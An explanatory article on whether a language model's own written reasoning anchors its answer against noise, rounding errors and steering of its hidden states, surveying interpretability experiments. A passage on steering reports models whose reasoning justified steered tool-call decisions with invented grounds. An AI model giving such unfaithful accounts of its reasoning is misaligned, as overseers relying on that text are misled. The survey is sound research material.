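# Chain-of-thought anchoring: how a model's own reasoning text stabilises its answer

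## How a model's own reasoning text becomes part of its input

Chain-of-thought anchoring is a proposed effect in language models that reason in writing before they answer. The text a model writes becomes part of the input to its later computation. The proposal is that this text pulls that computation back toward the answer the model would otherwise have given, even when someone interferes with the model's internal states. If the effect is real, reasoning models should be harder to disrupt by accident and probably harder to redirect on purpose.

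"Chain-of-thought anchoring" is not an established term in the research literature. Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments for other purposes, such as watermarking or checking whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. They mostly used open models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. The models had to be open because interfering with internal states requires a copy of the model, and companies with closed models offer access only through an app or a programming interface. The largest models now have trillions of parameters, so it's an open question how far the findings apply to them.

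### The generation loop

A user might ask a model how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 19. The model might write "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls, and 48 minus 19 is 29" and then answer 29. Everything the model writes before the final answer is the reasoning text, also called the chain of thought.

The model works by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides the work of answering a question into eight steps, several of which form a loop. The software first assembles the prompt, usually from the developer's standing instructions and the user's question, and splits it into tokens. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes these vectors through the layers of a neural network.

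Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. At each layer, a transformer holds one vector for every token position, called the hidden state (many papers say "activation"). Each layer adds to the hidden state. One part of the layer, attention, collects information from earlier positions, and another part processes each position on its own. From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

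Suppose that after "4 trays of 12 make" the model gives "48" a probability of 90%, and the software picks it. On the next pass, "48" is part of the input in the same way as "12" and "19", which came from the user. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that, in general, the prompt is the opening segment of the sequence and has no special status once generation starts. This describes how generation works, and training can still teach a model to treat a user's words differently from its own.

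The model usually picks each token partly by chance, so it can write different reasoning for the same problem on different runs. Before converting the scores to probabilities, it divides them by a setting called temperature. A lower temperature makes the likeliest token more likely to be picked. If "48" scores 5, "46" scores 3 and these are the only candidates, "48" has an 88% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and a 98% chance at 0.5.

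Users once had to ask for written steps. Reasoning models produce them by default because their developers explicitly train them to reason at length before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines the class by this training. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 27.6 sentences per response from five reasoning models and 14.4 from five ordinary ones on 100 varied tasks. The training typically rewards correct final answers on problems with checkable solutions. It doesn't grade the reasoning text directly, so, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the text improves only by helping the model reach a rewarded answer. This favours text that the model can use in later computation. Reasoning models might therefore show more anchoring than ordinary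 models asked to show their steps, though the training doesn't guarantee this.

### Two routes from earlier text to the next token

Earlier text influences later tokens both through the visible tokens and through hidden vectors that the model computed at each earlier position. For each position, attention uses a key, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value, which is the content that later positions take from it. In the formulas given in *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the model multiplies the position's hidden state by one fixed matrix to get the key and by another to get the value. The software stores these vectors for each layer in an attention cache, usually called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every past token on every pass. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes generation as two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt and fills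 the cache, then produces tokens one at a time, with each new token drawing on the cache and adding its own entry.

Without outside intervention, the tokens fully determine the cache, so deleting it and running the model over the same text again would reproduce it, apart from rounding differences. This no longer holds if an experimenter alters the hidden state at the token "48" in layer 10. The text still contains "48", but the keys and values that later layers store for that position change, and the model uses the altered entries to compute every later token. Deleting the cache and reprocessing the text would remove the change, except for any effect it had already had on the generated words.

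The routes also differ in where they deliver information. Within one pass, information moves only upward, so a hidden state in layer 20 can draw on layer 19 at earlier positions but not on layer 21. Korbak and colleagues note that written text is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Suppose a 30-layer model arrives at 4 × 12 = 48 in layer 20. Through the cache, later positions can use that result only in layers 21 to 30, which may be too few for the next step. Once the model writes "48", the token enters at the first layer, and all 30 layers can work on the subtraction. However, the text loses some detail. The token is the same "48" whether the model gave it a probability of 90% or 51%, and this loss of detail could let written text absorb a small disturbance.

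He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove the point about depth formally in *Ceiling of a Task*. A single pass has the same number of layers however long the input is, so some problems can't be solved in any fixed number of passes. A model can solve them only by writing intermediate results and building on them. The paper also proves that once the reasoning text is complete, a computation no deeper than a fixed number of passes can get the answer from the question and the text. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning text lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the text. Models therefore depend on their reasoning text to solve hard problems. Anchoring requires this dependence but isn't proved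 by it, since a model can depend heavily on its text and still lose its answer as soon as someone disturbs its hidden states.

The text also leaves out some of the information in the model's hidden states. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports an experiment on grade-school arithmetic that copied the hidden state at a single reasoning token into a second run, where the same model had to answer the same question directly. The copied state could lead to a correct answer even when the reasoning it came from was wrong, although useful states were more common in correct reasoning. States from verbs and names of things worked better than states from mathematical tokens. If the baker's model writes "46" by mistake, its hidden states may still hold the information it needs to reach 29.

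### Steering

A disturbance, in this field, is any change that someone makes to hidden states from outside. It can be random noise. It can also be steering, which means adding a chosen direction during generation in order to change behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, v is the direction and α is the steering strength. A common way to get v is to average the hidden states at one layer over passages that show some trait, then subtract the average over passages that don't. This roughly cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as grammar and general subject matter, and leaves the trait. To get a direction for expressed uncertainty, Venhoff and colleagues averaged hidden states over the passages where a reasoning model voiced doubt and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. The model voiced more doubt when they added this direction and less when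 they subtracted it.

The value of α is hard to interpret by itself because hidden states differ in size between models and layers. Venhoff and colleagues therefore scaled each direction to the length of the average hidden state, so an α of 1 adds a vector about as long as the hidden state itself.

Too large an α ruins the output because it erases almost everything that distinguishes one prompt from another. Transformers rescale hidden states to a standard size before using them. If one prompt produces the hidden state (3, 4) and another produces (−3, 4), rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are easy to tell apart. If v is (1, 0), steering with α = 100 changes the original states to (103, 4) and (97, 4), and after rescaling both are close to (1, 0.04).

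Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove more generally that as the steering strength α grows without limit, the model's scores come to depend only on v, not on the input. When they steered toward joy at a very high strength, words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" became the most likely next tokens. In other cases punctuation dominated and the output degenerated. Lower strengths often include a usable range. In a simplified model, they prove that as α rises, the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and then fall, and that tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than related ones.

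Their results limit when anchoring can matter and when an experiment can detect it. Reasoning text is part of the input, so a push strong enough to make the output independent of the input also overrides the reasoning text. Anchoring can only matter below that strength. For small pushes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the damage to a model's general predictions grows with the square of α, the strength of the push, so halving α cuts the damage to about a quarter. Any model will tolerate a weak enough push, with or without reasoning text, so an answer that survives a slight push is very little evidence of anchoring.

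### What counts as anchoring

The baseline for the comparison is the default path, which is the range of reasoning and answers that a model produces for a prompt when nothing disturbs it. It is a range because generation involves chance. For the baker's problem, it might include runs that multiply 4 by 12, runs that add 12 four times, and a few that wrongly answer 27. The wrong answers are included because the idea does not imply that the text pulls a model toward the truth.

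Anchoring is the part of an answer's stability under disturbance that comes from reasoning text already written. An answer can also survive because the disturbance was weak or in an irrelevant direction, or because the problem was so easy that the model would have got it right without any reasoning. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter has to hold the disturbance fixed and vary the text.

In psychology, anchoring means that people who see an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity tend to drift toward that number. Language models do this too, and *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) traces the drift mainly to shallow processing in the early layers. In that effect the number comes from outside, whereas chain-of-thought anchoring concerns text that the model itself wrote. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) reports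 that confident models resist a suggested number better, whether or not their confidence is justified. Confidence might similarly protect an answer against disturbed hidden states, in which case a careless experimenter would attribute that protection to the reasoning text.

Other papers on reasoning use "anchor" in different senses. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses it for single sentences with outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. In *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, "structural anchors" are single tokens, mostly digits when the problem is arithmetic. *Self-Anchor* (2025) presents a method for keeping a model's attention on the steps of a plan, and *AnchorCoT* (Ming, Wu and colleagues) has a model predict key entities before it reasons. None of these papers measures how much existing text protects an answer from interference.

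### Three claims to test

The general idea breaks down into three claims, and the evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

1. Written text absorbs small disturbances.
2. Written text makes steering weaker.
3. Written text carries forward whatever it contains, right or wrong.

*Echoes within the Reasoning* reports that answers stay stable across a broad range of low to moderate disturbances to hidden states during reasoning. Anchoring would predict this, but so would the square law for weak pushes, even without anchoring. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison in which the text varies.

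Steering toward a particular answer is a harder test of a model's stability than random noise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that pushes toward the opposite answer worked better than pushes in unrelated directions in every model tested. The gap was widest in the larger models, which were especially robust to arbitrary directions. A model can therefore look very stable under random disturbance and still change its answer when pushed in the right direction. In a test of whether models call software tools, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that one form of steering flipped the decisions of both models studied more than 53% of the time, and that the written reasoning often justified the new decision with invented grounds. In other runs the models resisted the steering, sometimes with longer reasoning.

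The claim that errors carry forward follows most directly from the loop. If the baker's model writes "4 trays of 12 make 46 rolls", the next step takes 46 as input, and even a correct subtraction gives the wrong answer, 27. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model was given reasoning text from a different question and that text heavily shaped its final answer. The same swap had a far smaller effect on a method that feeds vectors back into the model instead of words. The baker's model still has the original question in its input, though, and nothing in the process prevents it from redoing the multiplication.

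## How written tokens can absorb a small disturbance or spread it

A hidden state can shift by any amount, but the next token is either "48" or something else, so choosing a token acts as a threshold. If a disturbance is too weak to change which token the software picks, the text is the same as it would have been without the disturbance, and only the attention cache carries a trace of it.

Suppose the baker's model is about to write the product of 4 and 12. As in the earlier temperature example, the score (logit) for "48" is 2.0 higher than the score for "46", so their probabilities are 88.1% and 11.9%. A disturbance to the hidden states then cuts the gap to 1.8 and the probability of "48" to 85.8%.

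Software that uses greedy choice always takes the highest-scoring token, so it still picks "48" and would do so until the gap fell below zero. Software that samples draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, in this example, picks "48" if the number is below 0.881, or below 0.858 after the disturbance. If an experimenter uses the same random number with and without the disturbance, the two runs pick different tokens only when that number falls between the two cut-offs, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

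Most tokens are less uncertain than "48". Reducing a gap of 8.0 by 0.2 would change the pick only about 0.007% of the time. If one token in 25 is as uncertain as "48" and the rest are nearly certain, the average chance of a change is about 0.1% per token.

A 0.1% chance of flipping each token is small, but reasoning texts are long. If the disturbance acts at every token and the flips are independent, the chance that all 1,000 tokens of a text stay the same is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, so the text diverges in 63% of runs. After the first flip, the two runs have different inputs, and each new token can take them further apart. Even rounding differences between computer chips can start this process.

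A run can produce different text and still reach the same answer. The flipped token might turn "make" into "give", which makes no important difference, or it might turn "48" into "46", which could change the result. If about 60% of runs diverge and 90% of those still reach the same answer, the answer changes in only about 6% of all runs. Comparing the texts word by word would therefore make the model look much less stable than comparing the answers.

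The 6% also needs a baseline. Once two runs have diverged, they are much like two ordinary runs with different random numbers, which sometimes reach different answers too. If undisturbed runs that diverge also reach different answers 10% of the time, the disturbance has only produced variation that is normal for the model.

### What gets past the threshold

A disturbance can persist even when the text is identical, because later tokens still read the altered cache entries. Early entries may matter most. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* found that the information a model could use to solve a problem was concentrated in the middle-to-late layers and toward the start of the reasoning.

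A persistent disturbance can also enter the text without making it look odd, because sampling turns small shifts in probability into small shifts in how often words appear. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a 2-billion-parameter model along one of eight directions at every token, usually keeping the same direction for about 20 tokens. The software rebuilt the attention cache from the visible text each time, so past steering could affect later tokens only through the words. An ideal reader that knew the steered model's token probabilities could identify the active direction 76% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. A small model trained on the text identified it 58% of the time.

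This steering was much stronger than the disturbance in the baker example, but it shows that the threshold filters each token separately. A disturbance too weak to change most tokens can still leave a clear statistical pattern across a few dozen of them, and a model that continues the text may respond to that pattern.

### How the answer reads the text

How much protection the text gives also depends on what the model uses from it when it answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger model R1. On competition mathematics, the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning and relatively little to the question. The focus of some attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) moved through the reasoning from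 start to finish as the model wrote its answer.

Attention weights alone are weak evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning, because a model can attend to a token without using it. The question may also get less attention partly because it is shorter than the reasoning and further from the answer. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since they could flip the final answer by changing the hidden states at key reasoning tokens. The answer therefore depends on what the model stores at those positions, and a disturbance there can change the answer even if every word stays the same.

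Orderly reading of the reasoning is associated with correct answers. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three people label 200 solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems by whether the model's attention moved forward through the reasoning and kept returning to key steps, such as the problem's constraints and the conclusion. This pattern appeared in 159 of 171 correct solutions but only 3 of 26 incorrect ones, excluding three solutions on which the annotators disagreed. Steering models toward the pattern raised accuracy by up to 2.6%. However, the steering direction came from comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so the gain might have little to do with how the model reads.

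Very small models can use their written reasoning much more crudely, copying a number from the closing phrase even when the steps before it give a different answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on grade-school arithmetic. Liu used prefill, which places text at the start of a model's output as if the model had written it. The text contained correct reasoning and a closing phrase with a wrong number, and the model then completed the answer. The Qwen and Llama models gave the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. In the baker's case, the text would correctly work out that 29 rolls are left but close with "the answer is 31", and the model would answer 31.

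The wording around the number matters. When Liu added the number alone, without a phrase that presented it as the answer, the Qwen model copied it 45% of the time and the Llama model 26%. The pattern also appeared without prefilled text. When the models wrote their own reasoning, 96% to 97% of final answers matched its last number, and the match was nearly as common when the answer was wrong.

In another of Liu's comparisons, the Qwen model got 8% of problems right when given correct steps and a wrong final number. It got 40% when Liu cut the text off before the result, leaving most of the steps but no final number, and 11% with no reasoning text at all. The model could often finish the calculation from the steps, but it didn't do so when there was a number to copy.

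Copying would be an extreme form of anchoring. Once the model has written "29", a disturbance has to interfere with copying a number to change the answer, which is probably harder than interfering with a subtraction. But nearly all of the protection then comes from one token, so a disturbance that flips this token while the model is writing it also changes the answer.

Larger models are less likely to copy a wrong number. Liu found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time and a Llama model with 8 billion between 5% and 32%, depending on the number. Other factors matter too, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model copied the wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time in the cases where the test worked properly. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters copied it 71% of the time, somewhat less than the ordinary small Qwen and Llama models.

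In newer models, the useful information seems to be spread more widely through the reasoning text. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave fixed reasoning texts to models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Deleting the sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference to accuracy. Cutting progressively more from the end of the text lowered accuracy smoothly, without the sudden drop that copying a conclusion would produce. In one setup, accuracy was 50% without reasoning text, 84% with it and 70% with all its words shuffled.

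A single flipped token should do less harm when the evidence is this redundant. However, the difference from Liu's results may come from the tasks as much as the models. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, while a model solving the baker problem has to produce 29 itself. Shuffled tokens, for instance, did not help He and colleagues' models on competition mathematics.

### Corrections inside a single pass

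An answer can survive a disturbance for reasons unrelated to written reasoning. For example, later layers may undo the change before the model picks its next token.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the hidden state in an early layer of six models and found that small rotations had little effect on the hidden state in the second-to-last layer. The inputs were five-token snippets of web text, so the stability can't have come from reasoning text. It seems to develop in training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no stable regions in untrained models, and the boundaries of these regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. A small change just outside a boundary could alter the output a lot.

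The protection is weaker along some directions than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, then pushed hidden states along pairs of them. They described the point at which a combined push takes effect with the equation

(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

Here x and y are the parts of the push along each direction, and a and b are the sizes at which a push along each direction alone takes effect. If p is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the push, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction. For random directions p was about 2, and for concept directions it was about 2.3. An even mixture of two concepts therefore has to be about 5% larger than a push along one concept to have the same effect. The difference is modest but appeared in all six models, and it is another reason not to judge a model's stability by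 random noise alone.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) identified one process that could produce such damping. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The correction cancelled some directions almost entirely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest, without testing it directly, that this may be why steering often requires large strengths. Jerpelea similarly found that later layers could undo steering at a single layer, and so steered a dozen layers at once.

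These corrections could be mistaken for anchoring. Patrawala and colleagues found that the number of corrections per token rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. A long reasoning text might therefore help a model resist a disturbance just because it is long.

A disturbance can also fade without losing its effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added concept directions to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the added component shrank exponentially over the following layers, while the hidden state turned back toward its undisturbed direction. Yet when the experimenters disturbed one of ten sentences in an early layer and asked the model which one, it picked correctly up to 88% of the time, so some information about the disturbance had reached the output.

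Experiments that remove parts of a model also give mixed results. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was knocked out, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that compensation for removing a single attention head was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, though it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Self-repair within a forward pass is therefore common, but too unreliable to explain every answer that survives a disturbance.

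### Returning to the question

A model can also recover by attending to the question again, without relying on its earlier reasoning. If the disturbance starts after the model has processed the question, the question's cache entries are intact, and every later token can attend to them.

This explanation works best for easy problems. On a problem too deep for a single pass, the model has to write the intermediate results again or use the ones it has already written.

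Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, offer a mathematical account of reasoning in which the model returns to the question at every step. They treat reasoning as a chain of hidden states, where each state depends on the previous state and the question. They make two main assumptions. A small change in either input can cause only a proportionally small change in the next state (a property called Lipschitz continuity), and differences between states shrink from one step to the next. If someone changes the question by an amount δ, the change in the output after K steps is at most

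(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × δ

The constant γ, which is below 1, limits how much of a difference in one state carries over to the next. C limits how much the changed question adds at each step, and A is the largest effect it can have on the first state, per unit of change. If the answer stays the same whenever the output moves by no more than R, then no δ up to R divided by the expression in brackets can change the answer.

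Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions from this: the tolerated change grows with the number of reasoning steps, and no number of steps makes it unlimited. Their formula supports the second. As K grows, the guaranteed tolerance approaches R(1 − γ)/C, which is a finite number. This makes sense because the model keeps returning to the changed question, so the change enters again at every step. (The formula gives a guarantee, so a larger change might still turn out to be harmless.)

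The first conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. The tolerance grows with K only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). But both runs begin from the same blank state, so A is at most C, which is smaller than C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the guaranteed tolerance falls from 0.67R after one step to 0.57R after two, and approaches 0.5R as K grows. The claim that longer reasoning helps therefore rests on the paper's experiments.

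In those experiments, Wang and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same questions under differently worded prompts, and asked for between 1 and 16 reasoning steps. The answers varied less between prompts as the number of steps rose, which supports the idea that longer reasoning makes answers more consistent, but the effect eventually levelled off. The researchers changed the prompts and did not alter the hidden states during the reasoning.

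Under the same assumptions, if the question is intact and someone disturbs one state once partway through, the difference is multiplied by at most γ at each step. The paper's estimate of γ for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics is 0.75, so at most about 6% of the difference would be left after ten steps. Steering that continues throughout the reasoning adds a new difference at every step, so its effect wouldn't die out like this. These figures are rough at best, since the estimates of γ range from 0.01 to 0.90 across models and datasets.

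A more basic limitation is that the theory doesn't model tokens. Choosing a token breaks the assumption that small changes have small effects. If "48" and "46" are almost equally likely, a tiny change can swap them, and the next step then starts from a different number. If one is much more likely, the same change leaves the text as it was. Because the theory leaves out how tokens absorb or spread a disturbance, we can't use it to determine whether anchoring exists.

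### Three versions of the text

An experimenter can separate anchoring from the other explanations by applying the same disturbance in three conditions. In the first, the model answers without any reasoning text. In the second, the experimenter prefills reasoning that the model wrote without the disturbance, then disturbs the model as it answers. In the third, the model writes its reasoning under the disturbance and answers from that reasoning.

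Here is one possible outcome, with invented figures:

| Reasoning text | Answers that the disturbance changes |
|---|---|
| Removed | 40% |
| Fixed, from an undisturbed run | 10% |
| Rewritten under the disturbance | 25% |

In this case, keeping the original text lowers the rate of changed answers by 30 percentage points, which would be good evidence of anchoring. The reduction is half as large when the model writes the text under the disturbance, because some of the disturbance gets into the text. If the answer changed 10% of the time both with the text removed and with it fixed, the stability would have to come from something else, such as later layers or the question.

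The experimenter has to compare each disturbed answer with an undisturbed answer produced with the same version of the text, because removing the reasoning makes many answers worse even without a disturbance. The experimenter also has to control for length, since corrections between layers become more frequent as the text grows. To do this, the experimenter could replace the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length, or with something like the encyclopedia passages that Wang and Wei used, which matched the reasoning in topic and approximate length but barely improved accuracy.

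In the version with fixed text, the experimenter must also decide when the disturbance begins. If it begins only when the model starts to answer, the words and their cache entries are both intact. If it is already active while the model processes the prefilled text, the words are the same but their cache entries are different. Running the test both ways would show how much of the protection comes from the words alone. Another way to test the influence of the cache entries is to leave edited states in the cache after the steering stops.

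Wang and Wei used a design similar to part of this one, comparing fixed, shuffled and missing text, but their aim was to measure what the text contributes to accuracy, and they added no noise or steering.

Prefilling the reasoning with a mistake would help to test whether the model's answer is stable because it relies on the written text or because it returns to the question. Suppose the text says that 4 trays of 12 make 46 rolls, and the undisturbed model accepts this and answers 27. Under the disturbance, a model anchored to its text should keep answering 27, while one that returns to the question should give the correct answer, 29, more often.

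## Small disturbances to hidden states during reasoning

Weak or undirected disturbances test the first of the three claims, that written text absorbs small changes. None of the experiments below compares removed, fixed and rewritten reasoning under the same disturbance, so their results may have explanations other than anchoring.

### Pushing the digits

*Echoes within the Reasoning* aimed to hide an owner's signature in a model's hidden states, so it measured how far those states could be pushed before the answers changed. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that wrote out its steps. The test used only problems that the model had solved correctly from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems.

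Researchers added a vector of length α to the fourth-to-last layer's hidden states for the digits, the tokens to which the final answer was most sensitive.

Accuracy stays roughly flat over a broad range of disturbance strengths, then declines smoothly and levels off. In a check with 1,000 test examples and five random seeds, the model kept an average of 97.5% to 98.6% of its correct answers at strengths from 0 to 6, and 95.9% with the worst seed. The team defined the stable range as the strengths at which the model keeps at least 85% of its correct answers, and set its upper limit at 6.

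That end point is doubtful. It stayed at 6 when the team lowered the cutoff to 75% or raised it to 95%, but a smooth decline should cross those levels at different strengths. Perhaps 6 was the largest strength tested in this check, in which case the stable range extends further.

It's also hard to say how big a push of 6 is. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured an average hidden-state length of 189 in a middle layer of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model. A push of 6 would be about 3% of that, though hidden-state lengths in the late layers of the 7-billion-parameter model may be quite different. Jones also steered the larger model on a multiplication task, where the largest push that kept accuracy within 5 percentage points of normal was 1% of the hidden state's length. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and pushes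 differ, but a stable range found in one setup can't be assumed to hold in another.

The flat stretch would be evidence of anchoring if the answers changed more often without the reasoning text, but the team didn't run that comparison. The push shifted the model's token scores roughly in proportion to α before the effect levelled off, but at low strengths the shift was rarely enough to change the answer. The team worked with reasoning that the model had already written, so the digits probably stayed in the text while their hidden states changed. A push so late in the network also alters the attention cache in only the last few layers, so the model could still read "48" in the earlier ones.

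In a 2025 experiment with random noise, step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact while other behaviour that the models had learned in training degraded.

### Rounding errors

Rounding errors disturb hidden states even when nobody intends it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together. These errors affect every layer and token, and they aren't directed toward any particular answer.

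Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the consequences under greedy choice, which would give identical text every time if arithmetic were exact. They tested two reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and two ordinary models of similar size. They ran each model in 12 setups that combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The table gives standard deviations across the setups for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

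| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Length, AIME'24 (tokens) | Length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 119 | 124 |

The difference in length is partly due to the experiment's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the ordinary ones. But rounding is clearly the cause of the variation, since accuracy on AIME'24 stopped varying when Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers.

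On MATH500, at least 99.6% of the reasoning models' texts diverged somewhere among the 12 setups, on average within the first 80 tokens. In one example, the two most likely next words were "know" and "have". Their probabilities were 49.8% and 43.9% in one setup, but both were about 46.6% in another, with "have" slightly ahead. Despite these differences in the text, accuracy varied by less than 2 points across setups, similar to the small overall change in the watermarking experiment.

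AIME'24 looks much worse, but it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 9.2-point figure is close to the standard deviation you'd get if the model tossed a coin on each problem (9.1 points). It is therefore unclear whether rounding makes the model worse or just selects among answers it would have given anyway.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments with random sampling suggest the second. When they averaged 64 runs per problem in each of six setups, accuracy on AIME'24 varied by only 0.2 to 0.9 points in BF16. Chance alone could produce a variation of up to about 1.1 points, and using 32-bit numbers did not consistently improve accuracy. Rounding can therefore change which answer a particular run reaches, but it hardly affects how often the model is right, so in the terms used earlier, the model stays on its default path.

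Accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format on the same chip. On 100 GSM8K problems, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in the other format, so its total score differed by 1 point. It solved only about 28% of the problems. A Llama model of the same size, with a better prompt format, solved 66%, and rounding changed whether it was right in only 2% of cases.

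The weaker model was also much more consistent on a set of programming problems. Its two programs for a problem were identical only 26% of the time, but they both passed or both failed the tests 98% of the time.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found a similar contrast when they ran the same models in six software packages. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 62% and 78% on GSM8K depending on the package, while Qwen3 Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored between 94.0% and 94.4%. Some of the variation in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores may come from the packages' default settings, which Pape and colleagues identified as a separate cause of variation. Still, answers seem to withstand small disturbances mostly on problems that the model solves reliably, and this would be true with or without anchoring.

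### Close calls

Du and colleagues also tested the threshold argument directly. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they compared tokens where two runs first diverged with tokens in runs that stayed identical. The rounding errors in the hidden states were about equally large in both groups, but the median gap between the two highest token scores was about 0.00001 where the runs diverged and 5.9 where they didn't. Errors this small therefore change the text when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

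This puts reasoning models at a disadvantage because they have more near ties. Du and colleagues found that reasoning models produced identical text 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size. Digits, which matter most in arithmetic, were also eight times as common among the flipped tokens as among tokens overall.

Small errors can also grow before the model chooses a token. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tracked rounding errors through the layers and found that in the early layers they either died out or grew rapidly. Below a threshold that depended on the input, the errors vanished and the output stayed constant, but above it they could dominate the output until real differences in the input became large enough to outweigh them. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos, the tendency of tiny differences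 to grow over time, in the hidden states of models that reason in text, so writing in words doesn't guarantee stability.

Jones had three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer 256 GSM8K problems twice, changing only the batch size. Between 10% and 22% of each model's answers changed, 132 in total. None of these changes occurred in the 477 cases where the model finished within the length limits in both runs.

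This fits the idea that different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer as long as the model can complete them. But the problems a model finishes quickly are probably also easier. When Jones raised the reasoning limit for one model from 1,536 to 4,096 tokens and reran it on 128 problems, 17% of the answers still changed.

### Reasoning without words

If choosing tokens stabilises reasoning, a model that skips this step should be more fragile. In COCONUT (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the model skips it by feeding its last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. A hidden state used this way is called a latent token, and it has no threshold that could remove a small error.

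*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares written and latent reasoning under random noise. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed flat at low noise levels. With latent reasoning, it began to fall almost as soon as there was any noise, and it fell faster on GSM8K than on a logic task that requires exploring several possibilities. This is the most direct evidence that turning hidden states into words stabilises them.

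However, latent reasoning received the noise in the hidden states that the model would use next, while written reasoning received it in the states just before the output, where it mainly affects the choice of the next token. The result therefore confirms that choosing a token filters out noise, but it doesn't show what happens when a disturbance also reaches the attention cache.

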